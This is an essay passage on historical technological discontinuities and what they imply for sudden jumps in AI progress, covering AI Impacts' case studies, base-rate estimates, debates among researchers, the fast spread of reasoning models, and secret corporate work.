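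Researchers at AI Impacts first looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, using their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions. They then chose things to measure, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, preferring measures for which data existed, and collected historical figures.

The 21 case studies covered 38 trends. Of these, 20 had at least one jump of ten years or more, and 15 had at least one of a hundred. In all, the researchers counted 88 jumps, 39 of them large. But many of the old records are patchy, and a gap in the data can look like a leap. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that only ten events clearly broke with the past and were worth more than a century of earlier progress:

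- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of buildings
- the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of 1858
- two telegraph cables, in 1858 and 1866, in the speed of sending a message across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun of 1918, in the altitude reached by anything people had made
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, in the length of a single span
- nuclear weapons, in explosive power for a given weight
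- the first intercontinental missile, in the speed of delivering a weapon across the Atlantic
- a ceramic superconductor of 1987, in the temperature at which superconductivity survives

Several of these jumps came from crossing a threshold. Aeroplanes had been faster than ships for years before 1919, but they couldn't carry enough fuel to cross the ocean. The first one that could cross was immediately faster than every ship. If the Wrights' machine of 1903 had had the range, the jump would have been much smaller, because it was not much faster than a ship. AI methods may have similar thresholds. A system that makes too many mistakes to finish a long task alone is of little use for that task, but a small improvement in reliability could suddenly make it useful.

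Other jumps were in features that sounded impressive but were not what people most needed. The Paris Gun fired shells about 40 kilometres up, roughly six times the previous record, but had little military use. AI benchmarks can mislead in the same way, since a method can score far higher than earlier ones on one test without doing much for the economy. The ship and the bridge were such large jumps mostly because somebody decided to pay for something far bigger than anyone had built before.

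None of the ten is a clear case of a long-neglected idea that someone finally made work. The atomic bomb probably comes closest. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when he knew of no element that could sustain one. But only five years later, other physicists found that uranium splits, and they saw what it meant within weeks. Szilard's position was more like Lilienfeld's than Fleming's, because he lacked a material. The superconductor was a new compound, which physicists found within about a year of a discovery that pointed to its chemical family.

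Fleming's own discovery, penicillin, is a more telling example. It cures syphilis, but AI Impacts looked at deaths from the disease in the United States between 1916 and 2015 and found no jump of more than ten years' progress, either when the drug arrived or at any other time. Penicillin is one of history's best examples of a hidden method, and it saved a great many lives without visibly breaking this trend. Production took years to expand, and doctors already had other treatments.

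We can't use these counts to estimate how often an ordinary technology jumps, because the researchers went looking for jumps. AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in about 32% of its trends, and treats that frequency only as a loose upper bound. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *a prior for technological discontinuities*, took a broader sample of 50 technologies and judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had shown a big jump. He guessed that stricter checking might leave a third of those, or 8% of the sample.

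Sempere put the chance of a big jump in any given year at roughly 1% for a technology that shows one at some point. Together, his figures imply that an average technology has about a 1% to 2% chance of a big jump in a given decade. But AI research moves much faster than the average technology, so a decade may be the wrong unit of time.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought 24% was too high a starting point for AI and suggested something nearer 5%. One of his reasons was that people had worked on AI for 60 years and had probably found the easy improvements, which would be false if the hidden-method hypothesis were true. He also objected to counting jumps in how widely people use something. A new fuel, for example, can spread quickly without making homes much warmer.

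Another critic thought that the test for a jump should be whether the people who had to make decisions could see it coming, not whether progress looks smooth on a historian's graph. Shipbuilding may have progressed steadily in Europe, but to the Aztecs the change was sudden. This test seems right for anyone worried about surprise, and under it jumps would be more common than AI Impacts found.

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, raised a more basic doubt. He imagined an algorithm, much like a hidden method, that was quite unlike current ones and could reason like a human scientist without a huge amount of computing. He argued that such an algorithm either exists or doesn't, and that the lengths of bridges have no bearing on which is true. Carl Shulman, another researcher in the debate, replied that history is evidence about how ideas are distributed. In fields with thousands of contributors,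 including computer science, a single discovery has not usually mattered enough to make overall progress jump. It would be a "separate, additional miracle", he argued, for an algorithm to leap ahead without any worse predecessors.

Both points hold. The record can't rule out Bensinger's algorithm, but it suggests that anyone who claims to have one is claiming something rare. Christiano guessed that big jumps account for only about a tenth of progress on problems people care about.

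### How quickly AI researchers copy what works

A method can surprise people when it appears and still take time to spread. In AI that time has become short. Google bought the small company that Hinton and his two students had set up within six months of AlexNet's win in October 2012. Most teams in the 2013 contest used convolutional networks. By 2014 nearly all of them did, and the winning error rate had fallen to 6.7%, less than half of AlexNet's. Image-recognition researchers thus took one to two years to switch.

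Reasoning models spread faster. Developers use reinforcement learning to train these language models to write out a long chain of working before they answer. OpenAI released a preview of the first well-known one, o1, on 12 September 2024. The full model solved 74% of the problems on a difficult American school mathematics exam, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released that May. OpenAI did not publish how it trained o1 and hid most of the model's working from users.

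The Chinese company DeepSeek nevertheless showed a similar model in November, and Google did so in December. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which scored about 80% on the same exam, and published the model's weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. Anthropic added a reasoning mode to its Claude models in February. The main competitors therefore had similar models within about five months, and a training method was public after four.

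For this reason, the owner of a rediscovered method is unlikely to keep a monopoly on it for long after showing what it can do. Competitors learn from the demonstration that a solution exists and roughly what kind, so they can skip most of the failed attempts. The method can also go from obscure to standard before governments, or most companies, have decided what to do about it.

### Why secret work is the likelier surprise

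The reasoning models also show how a steady advance inside a company can look like a jump from outside. In November 2023, ten months before o1, the press reported on an OpenAI project called Q* that could do school-level mathematics. Researchers at the company saw the scores improve gradually, while most other people saw only 12% and then 74%. AlphaGo was a smaller example. DeepMind announced its victory over the professional in January 2016, three months after the match.

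Christiano had described this pattern in the earlier exchange about new ideas. He thought that when something seemed to appear suddenly in a big field, it mostly came from a large private project that had been kept out of public view for a while. A company might put in 20 person-years of work before announcing anything. He expected such surprises to become rarer, which seems to have been too optimistic.

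In 2026 the gap between what AI companies have and what they release is large enough to matter. The OpenAI model that disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May was unreleased, so mathematicians learned what it could do only from the finished result. Outsiders also see OpenAI's estimates of how well its agents do research only when the company publishes them.

Suppose a company keeps pace with the 3.6-month doubling of time horizons that METR measured, but holds back its best model for six months while nobody else releases anything better. Its private time horizon would grow steadily in that time, by about 3.2-fold. On the day of release, the public record would jump from 27 hours to about 86.

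Secrecy can only put a project so far ahead. In the debate over AI Impacts' figures, someone calculated what would have happened if the US government had secretly spent a trillion dollars on AI over five years, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of the largest known projects at the time. Because spending on the biggest training runs had been doubling every few months, the secret project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. That is a small jump on AI Impacts' scale, although it would be an enormous lead over competitors.

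A secret method is more likely to surprise people than a hidden one because its owners have already built and tested it. Someone still has to build and test a hidden method, and outsiders may notice any step that happens in public.

A neglected method could also become a secret one. The companies with the best research agents are best placed to re-test old ideas in bulk, and a company that found one that worked would have good commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. Its competitors would see a better model without knowing why it was better, and might never learn that the idea came from an old thesis.
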